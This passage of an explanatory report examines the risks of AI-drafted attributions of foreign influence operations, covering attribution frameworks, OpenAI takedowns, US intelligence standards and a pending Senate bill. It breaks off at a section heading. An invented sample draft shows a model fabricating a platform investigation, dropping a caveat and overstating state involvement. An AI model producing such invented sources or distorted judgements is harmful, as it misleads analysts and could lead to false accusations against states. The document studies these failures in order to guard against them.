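# Risks of AI-drafted attribution of influence operations to foreign states

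## How influence operations are attributed and where AI drafts the reports

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to shape what a target audience believes or does, for the benefit of whoever runs it. It may use fake social media accounts, forged letters, articles by invented journalists, or a research institute whose staff do not know who pays them. Governments, technology companies and research groups investigate these operations and publish threat reports, which describe hostile activity and often name who is behind it. Attribution is a reasoned claim about who is responsible. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, reserve the word for a methodical process of collecting evidence, assessing it and approving it for release. The claim can be as broad as "based in Russia" or as specific as "ordered by the Russian government".

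A misattribution names the wrong actor or overstates a state's involvement. Overstated involvement is easier to miss because the country is correct. For example, analysts might correctly trace an operation to a marketing firm in Iran but falsely accuse the Iranian government of running it.

Language models, AI systems that generate text by predicting it from patterns in their training data and the material a user gives them, now help write intelligence reports. The harm a mistake in such a draft could do depends on how analysts attribute influence operations and how much of the evidence others can see.

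### Why these operations are harder to attribute than intrusions

Attribution practice grew out of computer security, where forensic evidence usually settles whether a break-in happened, and the main hacking groups reuse tools and methods that specialists recognise. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, compare recognising a group this way with identifying a painter by the brushwork. Influence operations leave less distinctive evidence, because ordinary partisans and marketers also do much of what the operators do, such as repeating slogans or sharing one another's links. Sometimes investigators cannot tell one source from another using the available data.

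Joining a public argument is also legal, unlike breaking into a network, and it attracts people who sincerely hold the views they express. In 2018 Facebook removed a group that an adversary had set up to inspire a demonstration, after hundreds of real people had signed up. Pamment and Smith use the case to ask what exactly an investigator would be attributing, since the adversary had hardly created the issue that drew those people. To an outside observer, whoever planted a story may look much like the many people who passed it on. Asking who benefits can also mislead, because operators can make an operation look like someone else's work.

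Intrusion analysts' advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind a hacking operation. It describes a lone activist with stolen credentials who used AI to sustain a campaign that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Something similar presumably holds for propaganda. Smith and colleagues count signs of large resources, such as paid staff producing content, as support for a finding of state involvement, and AI makes it easier to appear to have a large staff.

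### The Information Influence Attribution Framework

Pamment and Smith set out what became the Information Influence Attribution Framework in a 2022 study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga and the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats. In January 2026, Smith and colleagues tested the framework on Russian operations aimed at Ukraine and its neighbours. The framework uses three kinds of evidence.

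Technical evidence includes traces such as domain registrations, server addresses, account data and payments. Payments are often the strongest of these and the hardest to get, because tracing them tends to require a company's records or a warrant. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, such as whether dozens of outlets publish the same wording within minutes. Analysts can code it against DISARM, a catalogue of about 391 behaviours. Contextual evidence covers the content, its timing and the politics around it. It requires the most interpretation, and outside researchers rely on it heavily. Of 59 reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 83% analysed narratives and 15% looked up who owned a website.

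Technical evidence can be weaker than it sounds. One of the 2026 cases concerns fondfbr.ru, the site of a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin. Prigozhin, who died in 2023, led the Wagner mercenary group and founded the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg. The site had carried a fabricated story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. Its registrant is listed as a "private person", it uses a Russian registrar, it shares a server address with about 1,700 other sites, and it renews a free security certificate every 90 days. Smith and colleagues concede that all these features also occur in harmless setups. The case seems to rest mostly on the site's link to Prigozhin, which was already public.

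Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, searched for mirror sites of RT and Sputnik, the Russian state outlets that the European Union banned in 2022. They counted a domain as part of RT's network only if it matched on at least two technical indicators. Some sites used RT's own name servers, and others reported their traffic to the same analytics account as known RT domains. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for these links. Yet a one-line summary could describe both this case and one with weaker evidence as "technical evidence links the site to Russia".

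Each kind of evidence can come from open sources, from proprietary sources such as companies' login records, or from classified sources such as intercepted communications and informants. Few analysts see all three. Organizations also weigh legal and ethical questions, including whether naming someone is proportionate and whether it could prompt a libel suit, expose an informant or set off a diplomatic quarrel. As a result, they sometimes say nothing publicly or soften their wording. Platforms write of "individuals associated with" a government or a party, and readers often cannot tell whether the phrase reflects thin evidence or legal caution.

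An attribution can stop at any of four grades of precision:

- actors based in a country, where the analyst can identify only the territory;
- individuals associated with an organisation, such as a foreign army, where it remains open whether they acted on government policy;
- an organisation associated with a country or acting on its behalf, where the analyst has found ties such as procurement contracts;
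- named individuals who work for that organisation on the country's behalf.

An attribution claim comes with a confidence rating. Smith and colleagues recommend a range, because a ministry's own account and the anonymous accounts that echo it should not get the same score.

Identifying the organisation behind an operation does not establish the state's role in it. Journalists and researchers knew the Internet Research Agency's name and city, for example, and knew that Prigozhin reportedly had influence with President Putin, but the Russian government did not own the firm. To classify a state's role, Smith and colleagues use a ten-stage scale that Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, devised for computer attacks. The lowest stages cover states that prohibit such activity, try but fail to prohibit it, or ignore it. These stages transfer poorly to propaganda because it is unclear what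 a government that protects free speech should have prohibited. The stages that matter most for an accusation are higher on the scale.

| Stage | What the state does | Evidence an analyst would look for |
|---|---|---|
| State-encouraged | Encourages an operation that third parties control | Officials endorse or repeat the narratives; the content fits state aims |
| State-shaped | Gives third parties some support, such as informal coordination | Narratives change when the state's do; operators and officials attend the same events or sit on the same boards |
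| State-coordinated | Coordinates third parties and helps them technically or tactically, often in secret | Shared information, procurement contracts, technical support |
| State-ordered | Directs proxies to act for it | Proof of direct command and control |
| State-executed or state-integrated | Uses its own staff and resources | Proof of direct government control, staff and resources |

(The remaining stage, state-rogue-conducted, covers officials who act without their government's approval.)

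Much of the evidence for the encouraged and shaped stages is circumstantial, and the decisive evidence for "coordinated" and higher stages tends to be in data that outsiders do not have. Smith and colleagues suggest that state-shaped activity may merit a diplomatic protest, whereas state-integrated operations justify sanctions or legal action. Even with good evidence, they gave a two-stage range for a campaign about Ukrainian corruption, judging it "state-shaped to state-coordinated" with high confidence.

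### Who publishes attributions, and what outsiders can check

Governments usually announce their conclusion but withhold the evidence. US special counsel Robert Mueller's report on the 2016 presidential election was a rare exception, though officials still blacked out 46% of its section on Russian influence operations.

Social media platforms publish far more often. Between 2018 and 2022, the three largest announced over 350 takedowns of coordinated manipulation. They usually said who was responsible but seldom released the data behind the claim. They give a few research teams advance notice, and those teams then write their own reports from public material, not from the evidence the platform used to assign blame. Pamment and Smith call the result an inherited attribution. Of the 59 reports they studied, 19 made an attribution, 26 cited someone else's, and ten added evidence to someone else's.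 Graphika, a company that maps online networks, said in one report that it could not verify a platform's claim about Russian military intelligence. Checking such claims has since become harder because platforms restricted researchers' access to their data in 2024 and 2025.

AI companies are the newest organizations to attribute influence operations. They see what operators type into their models, which no platform or university does. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes detecting and exposing covert influence operations as part of the company's mission. The company had exposed 30 of them in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small news site.

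Those findings, published on 8 October 2026 in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, are an example of a claim based on company data. OpenAI had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, one of which it named "Dark Clark". The operators of that cluster controlled a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman called Mia Clark, and hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, gives two grounds for calling the operators Russian. They wrote their prompts mainly in Russian, and they appeared to be in Russia, using VPNs to disguise their location. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), much of the remaining detail came from progress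 reports that the operators had ChatGPT write for their superiors.

An outsider can verify some of this. For example, the operators claimed that they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events featuring a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, and matching stories did run in the Peruvian and Polish press. But the attribution depends on the prompts, the account records and the signals that placed the users in Russia, which an outsider cannot inspect. OpenAI's view was also limited. It found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and it warned against taking their claims of impact at face value.

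OpenAI placed the accounts in Russia but did not identify who ran them. The operators had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to Prigozhin's influence business. They had also claimed credit for stunts that others had already tied to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president bought Cartier collars for his dogs. This overlap is weak evidence, because the operators often claimed other people's work. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both operations. It also describes leaked documents, covered in February 2026 by the journalists' group Forbidden Stories and its partners, which say that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. The accounts in Russia are therefore possibly linked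 to Politology, which the intelligence service reportedly took over. Lautman's headline keeps both "possible" and "reportedly", and a report that dropped those words would turn a claim about location into an accusation against a government agency.

The users behind the second cluster, "Bogus Bylines", appeared to be in Iran and placed almost 100 articles under seven false names. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial firm working for hire, but could not identify the firm or its client. "Iranian influence operation" is the natural shorthand, but many readers will take "Iranian" to mean the Iranian state. OpenAI also named none of the publications that ran the articles, although NPR identified two of them.

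### Where a language model can enter the work

AI can first be used in collection. An analyst may face thousands of posts in several languages, and a model can sort them, flag those that look coordinated and set the rest aside, which determines what a human reads. It can also translate, where small words matter. The Russian *yakoby*, for example, marks a statement as merely alleged, and a translation that omits it presents the allegation as fact. The model can summarise long documents, including other bodies' threat reports with all their hedges. It can compare hypotheses by setting out how well the evidence fits a state agency, a contractor or a domestic political group. Finally, it can draft the key judgements, the short conclusions at the head of an intelligence assessment, and edit the whole assessment for clarity.

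In April 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency, told a Washington audience that the agency had recently used AI to create what the summary in OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* calls its "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement and adds that Ellis expected "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The agency had tested 300 AI projects over the previous year, including in data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

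Ellis told Defense One (2026) that the assistants will help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, and flag trends for human analysts to review. The agency expects to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade. Ellis also promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts" and that humans will continue to make the important decisions.

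That promise is in tension with the plan to have software help draft key judgements, because in an attribution the key judgement is the accusation. Whoever writes the first draft chooses which suspect to name first and how strongly to word the accusation, and an analyst who corrects the draft starts from those choices. Analysts have always inherited drafts from colleagues, though, and a model that checks a draft against written standards might catch faults that a tired human would miss. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on error rates, and the CIA has not published any.

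The agency also has not said what the autonomous report was about, which model wrote it, what material the model had, who received the report, or whether anyone reviewed it first. "Autonomous" could describe a system that chose its own subject, or one that drafted an answer to an analyst's question for someone to check. No public information connects the report with an influence operation. The disclosure does show that the agency was willing to have a model write an entire report.

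### Four ways a draft can go wrong

A model can spoil an attribution even when all the evidence it works from is genuine. The crudest way is to cite a source that does not exist, such as a domain record, a ministry's statement, or a threat report with a plausible title. In most fields, a reader could look for the source and find nothing. But readers of attributions are used to evidence they are not allowed to see, so an invented reference to "platform data" or "a partner service" is less likely to stand out.

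A model may also supply the actor from its training data. Suppose an analyst gives it a file on a fake think tank, and nothing in the file identifies the owner. Published reports on such cases name Russia more than anyone else. In the sample that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 49% named Russia and 12% named Iran, the next most common. A model trained on this literature could well write "Russian". The guess would often be right, which adds to the problem because reviewers stop checking guesses that are usually right. But the draft would still present a pattern in past cases as a finding about this one. Like the invented source, this is a fabrication because nothing in the supplied documents supports it.

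A model can distort an attribution by dropping qualifications, without inventing anything. In a report on a network of Chinese origin, OpenAI noted that one account had posted images also shared by an earlier operation, but wrote that the overlap was not enough to establish a connection conclusively. An edit for brevity might keep the mention of the overlap but cut that caveat. It could also easily replace the framework's terms "state-encouraged" and "state-coordinated" with "state-backed". Human writers were blurring these distinctions long before language models. Pamment and Smith criticise undefined labels such as "Kremlin-backed", which do not make clear how far the government was involved. A model summarising a text that uses such labels cannot recover the distinction from it.

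Finally, a draft can count one source as several. Within two days of OpenAI's October findings, NPR, Antoniuk, Lautman and Bot Mutiny had all written about them. Some added comment or background, but all four relied on records that only OpenAI held for the central claim that the users were in Russia and Iran. A model that received all five texts could report that five sources agree. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. Inherited attributions make the mistake easy, because a research group's name on the cover looks like a second opinion even where the group has only repeated the platform's attribution.

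## What analytic standards require, with a worked calculation

The United States publishes its rules for intelligence analysis, so anyone can check whether following them would expose an invented source, a guessed culprit, an omitted caveat or a source counted twice. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issues the main rules as numbered Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). These directives bind only government agencies, so platforms, AI companies and research groups set their own standards for the attributions they publish.

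### The nine tradecraft standards

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or ICD 203, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft standards" for the written product. Analysts should:

1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their major judgements;
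3. distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements;
4. analyse alternative explanations;
5. show why the analysis matters to its readers and what it implies;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how their judgements agree with earlier ones or depart from them;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use visual information where it helps.

Several of these standards bear directly on attribution. Analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. For example, they might assume that only one government had a motive to run the operation. They should also identify and assess plausible alternatives, above all where the uncertainty is significant or an improbable outcome would have large effects, as is often the case with accusations against foreign states.

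Under the eighth standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce their risk of being wrong. A report that lists five suspects when the evidence clearly favours one would fall short, as would a false accusation. The standard also treats a judgement as accurate only if the reader receives the message the analyst meant to send. This test is awkward to apply to a draft written by a model, because the analyst may have had no message in mind before reading it.

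### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 distinguishes likelihood, which is how probable the analyst thinks a statement is, from analytic confidence, which is how good the analyst thinks the evidence and reasoning behind it are. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads. An analyst relying on a single untested informant might judge a state's involvement likely but have low confidence in that judgment.

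To express likelihood, analysts must choose from two rows of seven terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. British government analysts use a similar scale, the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets their professional standards.

| US terms (either row) | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
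| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

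A probability of exactly 20% fits two US terms because adjacent ranges share endpoints, while 52% fits no British term because the British ranges have gaps between them. The scales differ most in the middle. "Realistic possibility" has no US counterpart, so a model that merged a British assessment with an American one would have to replace the term. Replacing it with "likely" would raise the judgement by a whole band, though the sentence would still look properly worded.

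ICD 203 bars US analysts from stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. It gives numerical ranges for likelihood terms such as "very likely", but does not define "high confidence" or give it a number. It mentions only what confidence may rest on, such as the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. A reviewer therefore has to go back to the evidence to test a claim of "high confidence".

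### Sourcing rules and circular reporting

ODNI's companion directive on citations, ICD 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a specific judgement depends on one. The endnote must include who produced the source, its date and an identifier that lets a reader retrieve it. A reader who tries to retrieve an invented report will fail, even if its title and date are plausible.

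Analysts must also supply a source descriptor, a short account of what makes the source more or less credible, such as its access, motives or age. For intelligence and diplomatic sources, they must take the descriptor from the source document itself. If they change it substantially, they must flag the change and give a reason. In effect, this rule protects qualifications in the description of the source, but not every "possibly" elsewhere in the text.

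Two further provisions deal with circular reporting, which is usually unintentional. For example, an agency tells two partners about a suspicious network, both mention it in their own bulletins, and an analyst at a fourth organisation counts the bulletins as two confirmations. ICD 206 directs analysts to cite the most original usable source. It also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which is a paragraph on the source base as a whole. The statement should identify the sources that matter most to the key judgements and those that meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another.

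These provisions require analysts to trace each report to its origin. Language models can make that harder, because shared wording is often the clue that two reports have a common source, and a model that paraphrases both removes that clue.

ICD 206 has gaps that matter for attribution. It applies only to the types of product that agencies have put on a central list, and an agency can request exemptions. In a crisis, analysts may issue a product without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. A government could accuse a state and receive its reply before analysts had added the sourcing. Agencies must also remove sourcing information before releasing a product to the public, so the accused state, journalists and foreign governments would see the conclusion without the references that might reveal that a cited report was invented.

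### Rules written for AI

In March 2024, American intelligence agencies said they needed new tradecraft and training to counter the dangers of generative AI, including false information (The Washington Times, 2024). That December, ODNI issued Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, which applies the sourcing rules to public and commercially available information. According to Federal News Network, the standard replaced a 2017 document that was not public, and it covers both purely open-source analysis and analysis that combines open and secret sources.

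The 2017 version did not mention AI. The new one requires analysts to cite AI tools in enough detail for a reader to judge what the tool contributed. According to Pangea Research, which writes about open-source methods, the standard treats an AI tool like any other source, with its training data corresponding to a human source's access and its accuracy rate to that person's reliability. The model version, prompt and settings also matter because changing any of them can change the output.

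If a data provider did not create the material it supplies, the citation should also identify the original owner and any changes made to the material. This may be the more useful rule for influence operations, because investigators often rely on commercial platforms that collect social media posts and add information to them, and a label such as "coordinated" or "linked to State A" could come from the vendor's software.

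A citation can document the use of AI without making the output more reliable. In *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post for the data company Babel Street, Mason reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for generative AI. It consists of the platform's name and a prompt asking for a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. A reader learns which tool the analyst used and what they typed, but not whether the citations exist. The prompt is also risky, because a model told to include citations may invent them if it doesn't have the documents.

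Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, signed ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI, 2025), in January 2025. It deals with AI more broadly. Staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to review, challenge and reject its recommendations. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for instance with a watermark. They must also keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practical, audit their systems, and have a process for handling inaccurate outputs. Where relevant, they must design AI so that analysts can still comply with ICDs 203 and 206.

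Each of these duties leaves agencies some discretion. A requirement that people be able to review a draft does not require them to review it. Agencies can withhold the notice about AI for operational or security reasons or to protect sources and methods, and those reasons will often apply to intelligence on foreign operations. They can also waive minimum risk practices if they report the waiver within three days.

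Most of ICD 505 also does not apply to AI that is free to the public, unmodified, and used on the same terms offered to everyone else. If an analyst used a free chatbot to draft an unclassified report about fake accounts, the directive's notice requirement would not apply, but the citation rules would still cover the tool. The exemption means agencies do not have to register every search engine and translation site, but it also covers tools that nobody in the agency has tested.

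### What the Senate bill would change

These directives are executive policy, which a later director can rewrite. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615, 2026) would put much of ICD 203 into law. Section 603 repeats the five general standards and the nine tradecraft standards, mostly in the directive's own words, but changes "should" to "shall" in many places. It leaves out the instruction not to avoid difficult judgements.

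Section 603 would also require products that draw on several types of intelligence to include a section explaining their tradecraft, covering the sources, uncertainties, assumptions, alternatives, and how the judgements compare with earlier ones. Products under 300 words and those for the President's Daily Brief, the summary that the president and senior advisers read, would be exempt. Both exemptions are practical, since a long methods section would swamp a short item. But a wrong attribution could do the most damage in a brief item for the president, which would carry the least explanation.

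The bill's AI provisions mostly call for studies. Section 703 would have the agencies' chief AI officers examine whether to identify intelligence that AI generated or materially changed, and how to preserve that information from one product to the next. A label that survived copying would help analysts spot circular reporting, because they could see that two bulletins came from the same model's draft. The section would also require a review of how agencies test AI, and a system for tracking incidents that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems. It is unclear whether an invented source would count as such an incident.

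Section 703 is stricter about AI agents. It would require the director of national intelligence to issue policy guidance on them and to consider controls such as logs of what agents do to intelligence data. However, its definition of an agent excludes most drafting assistants, because they only produce information or advice for a human to act on. The bill's firmest labelling rule, in section 706, applies to intelligence that could inform lethal targeting and would not cover attributions of influence operations. Those labels would have to identify the AI system, its task and a person to contact, and stay visible to everyone who later handled the material.

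The committee did see a link between faulty analysis and conflict. Section 707 would set up research into how the agencies' own use of AI could cause inadvertent escalation with foreign nations. The first scenario it lists is analytic judgements that fail to weigh alternative explanations properly, and another is rushed use that leaves no time for independent verification. A false attribution fits both descriptions, although the section does not mention attribution. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the agencies, would simulate some of the scenarios and look for remedies. Section 708 would fund research on what happens when an adversary's AI interacts directly with intelligence systems that contain AI.

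The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 20 May 2026. In July the House Intelligence Committee approved its own version, which also prioritises AI and oversight, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). Both chambers would have to pass the same text before it could become law, and the research under sections 707 and 708 would still depend on Congress funding it.

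### A sample draft tested against the rules

An invented case makes it easier to see how the rules work. Suppose an analyst is investigating 212 fake accounts that oppose a port agreement. The file contains hosting records for the network's websites, a comparison of its posts with State A's official media, and a bulletin from a partner office. It also contains a research group's note that one account shared images with an earlier State A operation, an overlap the group considered too slight to establish a connection. The analyst asks a language model for a draft and receives this:

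> We assess with high confidence that State A very likely directed a network of 212 fake accounts opposing the port agreement. The network's websites used a hosting company that State A's operators favour, and its posts repeated State A's official narratives. A platform's investigation linked the accounts to a State A contractor (endnote 1). A partner bulletin corroborated the link (endnote 2). One account shared images with an earlier State A operation (endnote 3). We considered whether domestic activists ran the network, but judge this unlikely because the accounts were closely coordinated.

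The model invented the platform's investigation in an earlier draft, which the analyst sent to the partner office for comment. The partner's bulletin then repeated the claim.

The opening sentence breaks a clear rule by combining "high confidence" with "very likely". A reviewer could spot this without knowing the case, and so could simple software. Splitting the sentence in two fixes this but leaves a worse fault, the word "directed". On the scale of state responsibility that attribution specialists use, direction requires proof of command and control, and the file contains none. ICD 203 requires evidence for every judgement, but to enforce that here, a reviewer must know both the file and what "directed" implies.

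Both claims in the sentence about hosting and narratives are true, but they are strong evidence only if few other people use the hosting company or repeat those narratives. The sentence doesn't state that assumption. If the company has thousands of unrelated customers, the hosting records are weak evidence. ICD 203 requires analysts to state the assumptions an argument depends on, but nothing in the text shows that one is missing, so a reviewer would have to think of it independently.

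The invented investigation is the easiest serious fault to catch, because a reviewer who looks up the identifier in endnote 1 finds nothing and asks the analyst where the report came from. But if nobody looks, or the reviewer assumes the report is in a system they don't have permission to search, the endnote makes the draft appear better sourced than an honest one.

Endnote 2 passes that check, because the bulletin is real and contains the claim. Given ICD 206's preference for the most original source, the reviewer should then trace the claim back to the platform's supposed investigation. The reviewer can do that only if the bulletin's writers recorded where they got the claim. If they wrote "the accounts are linked to a State A contractor" and cited nothing, the reviewer can trace the claim no further than the bulletin, which is a genuine document from a trusted partner.

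The sentence about shared images gets even further through review, because the research group's note exists, the group is the original source, and the images did match. The draft omits only the group's view that the overlap was too slight to establish a connection. The reviewer has to read the note to notice the omission, and might miss it by searching for the matching passage and stopping one line too early.

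The last sentence rejects one rival explanation and gives a reason. But close coordination would also be expected from a marketing firm working for a private client, or from someone imitating State A, and the draft mentions neither. ICD 203 calls for plausible alternatives without setting a number, so a reviewer using a checklist could still mark analysis of alternatives as done.

The reviewer could also note that the draft omits whether the judgement is new, what it implies for policy, what evidence would change it, and the fact that AI wrote it. The model could add all of this in seconds, along with a fluent source summary statement describing the platform's investigation as the most important source. The revised draft would comply with more of the rules and be more persuasive, but it would still accuse State A based on a report that does not exist.

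A reader can see faults of form in the draft itself, but can find the worst faults of substance only by comparing it with other material. The standards had this weakness before AI, and an essay on reforming tradecraft in The Cipher Brief warns that they can turn into a "performative" exercise. Language models add to the danger because they produce the right form so easily. Careful citations and balanced alternatives in a human draft were once some evidence that the writer had done the work, but they are much weaker evidence in a model's draft. The tests of AI summaries address how often models make such mistakes of substance.

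### How the odds change

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the invented report and its echo could matter. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1:4 that State A is responsible mean one chance that it is against four that it is not, a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio:

> likelihood ratio = probability of seeing this evidence if State A is responsible ÷ probability of seeing it if State A is not

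To update, the analyst multiplies:

> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 counts against State A, and a ratio below 1 counts in its favour. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

Suppose that before examining the network, the analyst puts the odds that State A is responsible at 1:4, perhaps because it ran one in five comparable operations. The hosting evidence is three times as likely if State A is responsible as if it is not, and the matching narratives are twice as likely. The analyst then assigns a likelihood ratio of 5 to the platform's supposed investigation and 3 to the partner's bulletin. All these inputs are illustrative rather than measured from real operations.

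| Evidence added | Ratio | Odds for State A | Probability | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1:4 | 20% | Unlikely (borders on very unlikely) |
| Hosting | 3 | 3:4 | 43% | Unlikely |
| Matching narratives | 2 | 6:4 | 60% | Likely |
| Invented investigation | 5 | 30:4 | 88% | Very likely |
| Bulletin repeating it | 3 | 90:4 | 96% | Almost certain |

The genuine evidence supports "likely", with a 40% chance that someone else is responsible. The invented investigation and the bulletin together cut that chance to about 4%. Both should have had a likelihood ratio of 1, because the model could have invented the investigation just as easily if State A were innocent, and the partner would then have repeated the claim either way.

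Analysts may multiply ratios only if each one measures what the new evidence adds to what they already know. The bulletin would add nothing even if the platform's investigation were real, because it would only repeat a report they already have. The same caution applies to the genuine evidence. If many of the hosting company's customers are local admirers of State A, who would repeat its narratives anyway, the matching narratives should get a ratio below 2.

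Circular reporting also makes errors hard to undo. Suppose a reviewer discovers that the investigation is fabricated and removes it, dividing the odds by 5. If nobody realises that the bulletin depended on it, the odds fall only to 18:4, or 82%. The judgement is still "very likely", and it rests partly on the bulletin, which passes every check of whether it exists.

The effect of the bad sources also depends on the starting probability. For a state that began at 5%, the genuine evidence would raise the probability to only 24% ("unlikely"), but adding the two bad sources would raise it to 83% ("very likely"). For a state that began at 50%, the corresponding figures are 86% and 99%. False evidence therefore distorts the conclusion most when the suspect is improbable, while the error for a usual suspect is smaller and harder to notice.

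Treating a model's guess about the culprit as evidence can count State A's record twice. The analyst's prior odds of 1:4 already reflect that record. If the model names State A because its training data contain the same record, its answer adds no new information. An analyst who still gave that answer a likelihood ratio of 2 would move from 60% to 75%.

Losing a qualification has a subtler effect. The table leaves out the shared images, which the research group considered weak evidence. With a ratio of 1.2, they would raise the probability from 60% to 64%. An analyst who read only the model's unqualified statement might use a ratio of 2 and arrive at 75%. Both figures count as "likely", so the final wording would not reveal the mistake. But at 75%, one more modest piece of evidence would raise the judgement to "very likely".

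Errors can also protect a guilty state. If the model left the hosting records out of its summary, the remaining evidence would give odds of 2:4, or 33%, and the report would call State A's involvement "unlikely". Checking only for unsupported statements would not catch the omission, because every sentence in the draft would be true.

ICD 203 requires the words in the last column but not the arithmetic, and analysts can rarely measure these ratios. But even a rough calculation is useful, because the analyst has to ask how much each source adds. A reader who sees only "almost certain" cannot tell that the judgement would fall to "likely" without one invented report and the report that repeats it.

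### Who enforces the standards

The agencies mostly enforce the standards themselves. ICD 203 requires each one to evaluate its products against the standards, train its analysts every year and appoint someone to hear their concerns. ODNI also reviews products on particular subjects or regions it chooses each year, and reports the findings to Congress. An analyst who thinks a product is biased or badly argued normally complains within the agency first, and can then go to ODNI's independent ombuds. ODNI's reviews might never cover a mistaken attribution if its subject was not chosen that year.

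Agencies can also withdraw a product. The CIA (2026) announced on 20 February that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products because they did not meet tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had selected them from hundreds of reports from the previous decade. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, led an internal review that reached the same conclusion. Two months after the announcement, Ellis described the agency's first autonomous intelligence report.

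The agency released three of the products in redacted form. They concerned women in white supremacist recruitment, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. None was an attribution of an influence operation. The agency did not explain in its announcement which tradecraft standard each product had breached. Because the other 16 remain secret, outsiders can test its reasoning only by reading those three.

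*Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) objects that the retractions were themselves political. Stabile cites reports that former officials who read the three products found no sign of bias or poor tradecraft, only the policy priorities of earlier administrations. He looks most closely at the product on white supremacist recruitment and argues that later events supported its main judgement. He notes that the advisory board's members include Devin Nunes, a former congressman who had disputed the intelligence agencies' findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Stabile is a strong critic of the administration, and his detailed argument covers only one of the 19 products. But he bases it on a publicly available text, whereas the CIA published no comparable analysis of what was wrong with that product.

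Ratcliffe and Stabile appeal to the same standard, independence from politics, and ICD 203 provides no neutral judge between them. This matters for attribution because governments often have a stake in who gets the blame. Stabile recalls that in May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the two most senior officials of the National Intelligence Council. The council had reportedly produced an assessment that contradicted the administration's account of the Venezuelan government's connection to the gang Tren de Aragua. That dispute concerned a state's responsibility for a group outside its formal control, which is also the hardest question in attributing an influence operation.

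The retractions were also slow. The CIA had issued the three published products between January 2015 and October 2021, so the errors it alleged had stood for four to eleven years. A falsely accused state would probably respond within days.

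## Past attributions that were wrong, unproven or disputed

Analysts were blaming the wrong actor, or claiming more than they could prove, long before they had language models. In the cases described here, some people relied on scoring software or automatic labels, but no language model is known to have drafted any of the claims. The cases still matter for AI drafting because they show where attributions tend to go wrong. Models also learn from old attributions, whether right or wrong.

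### The Hamilton 68 dashboard

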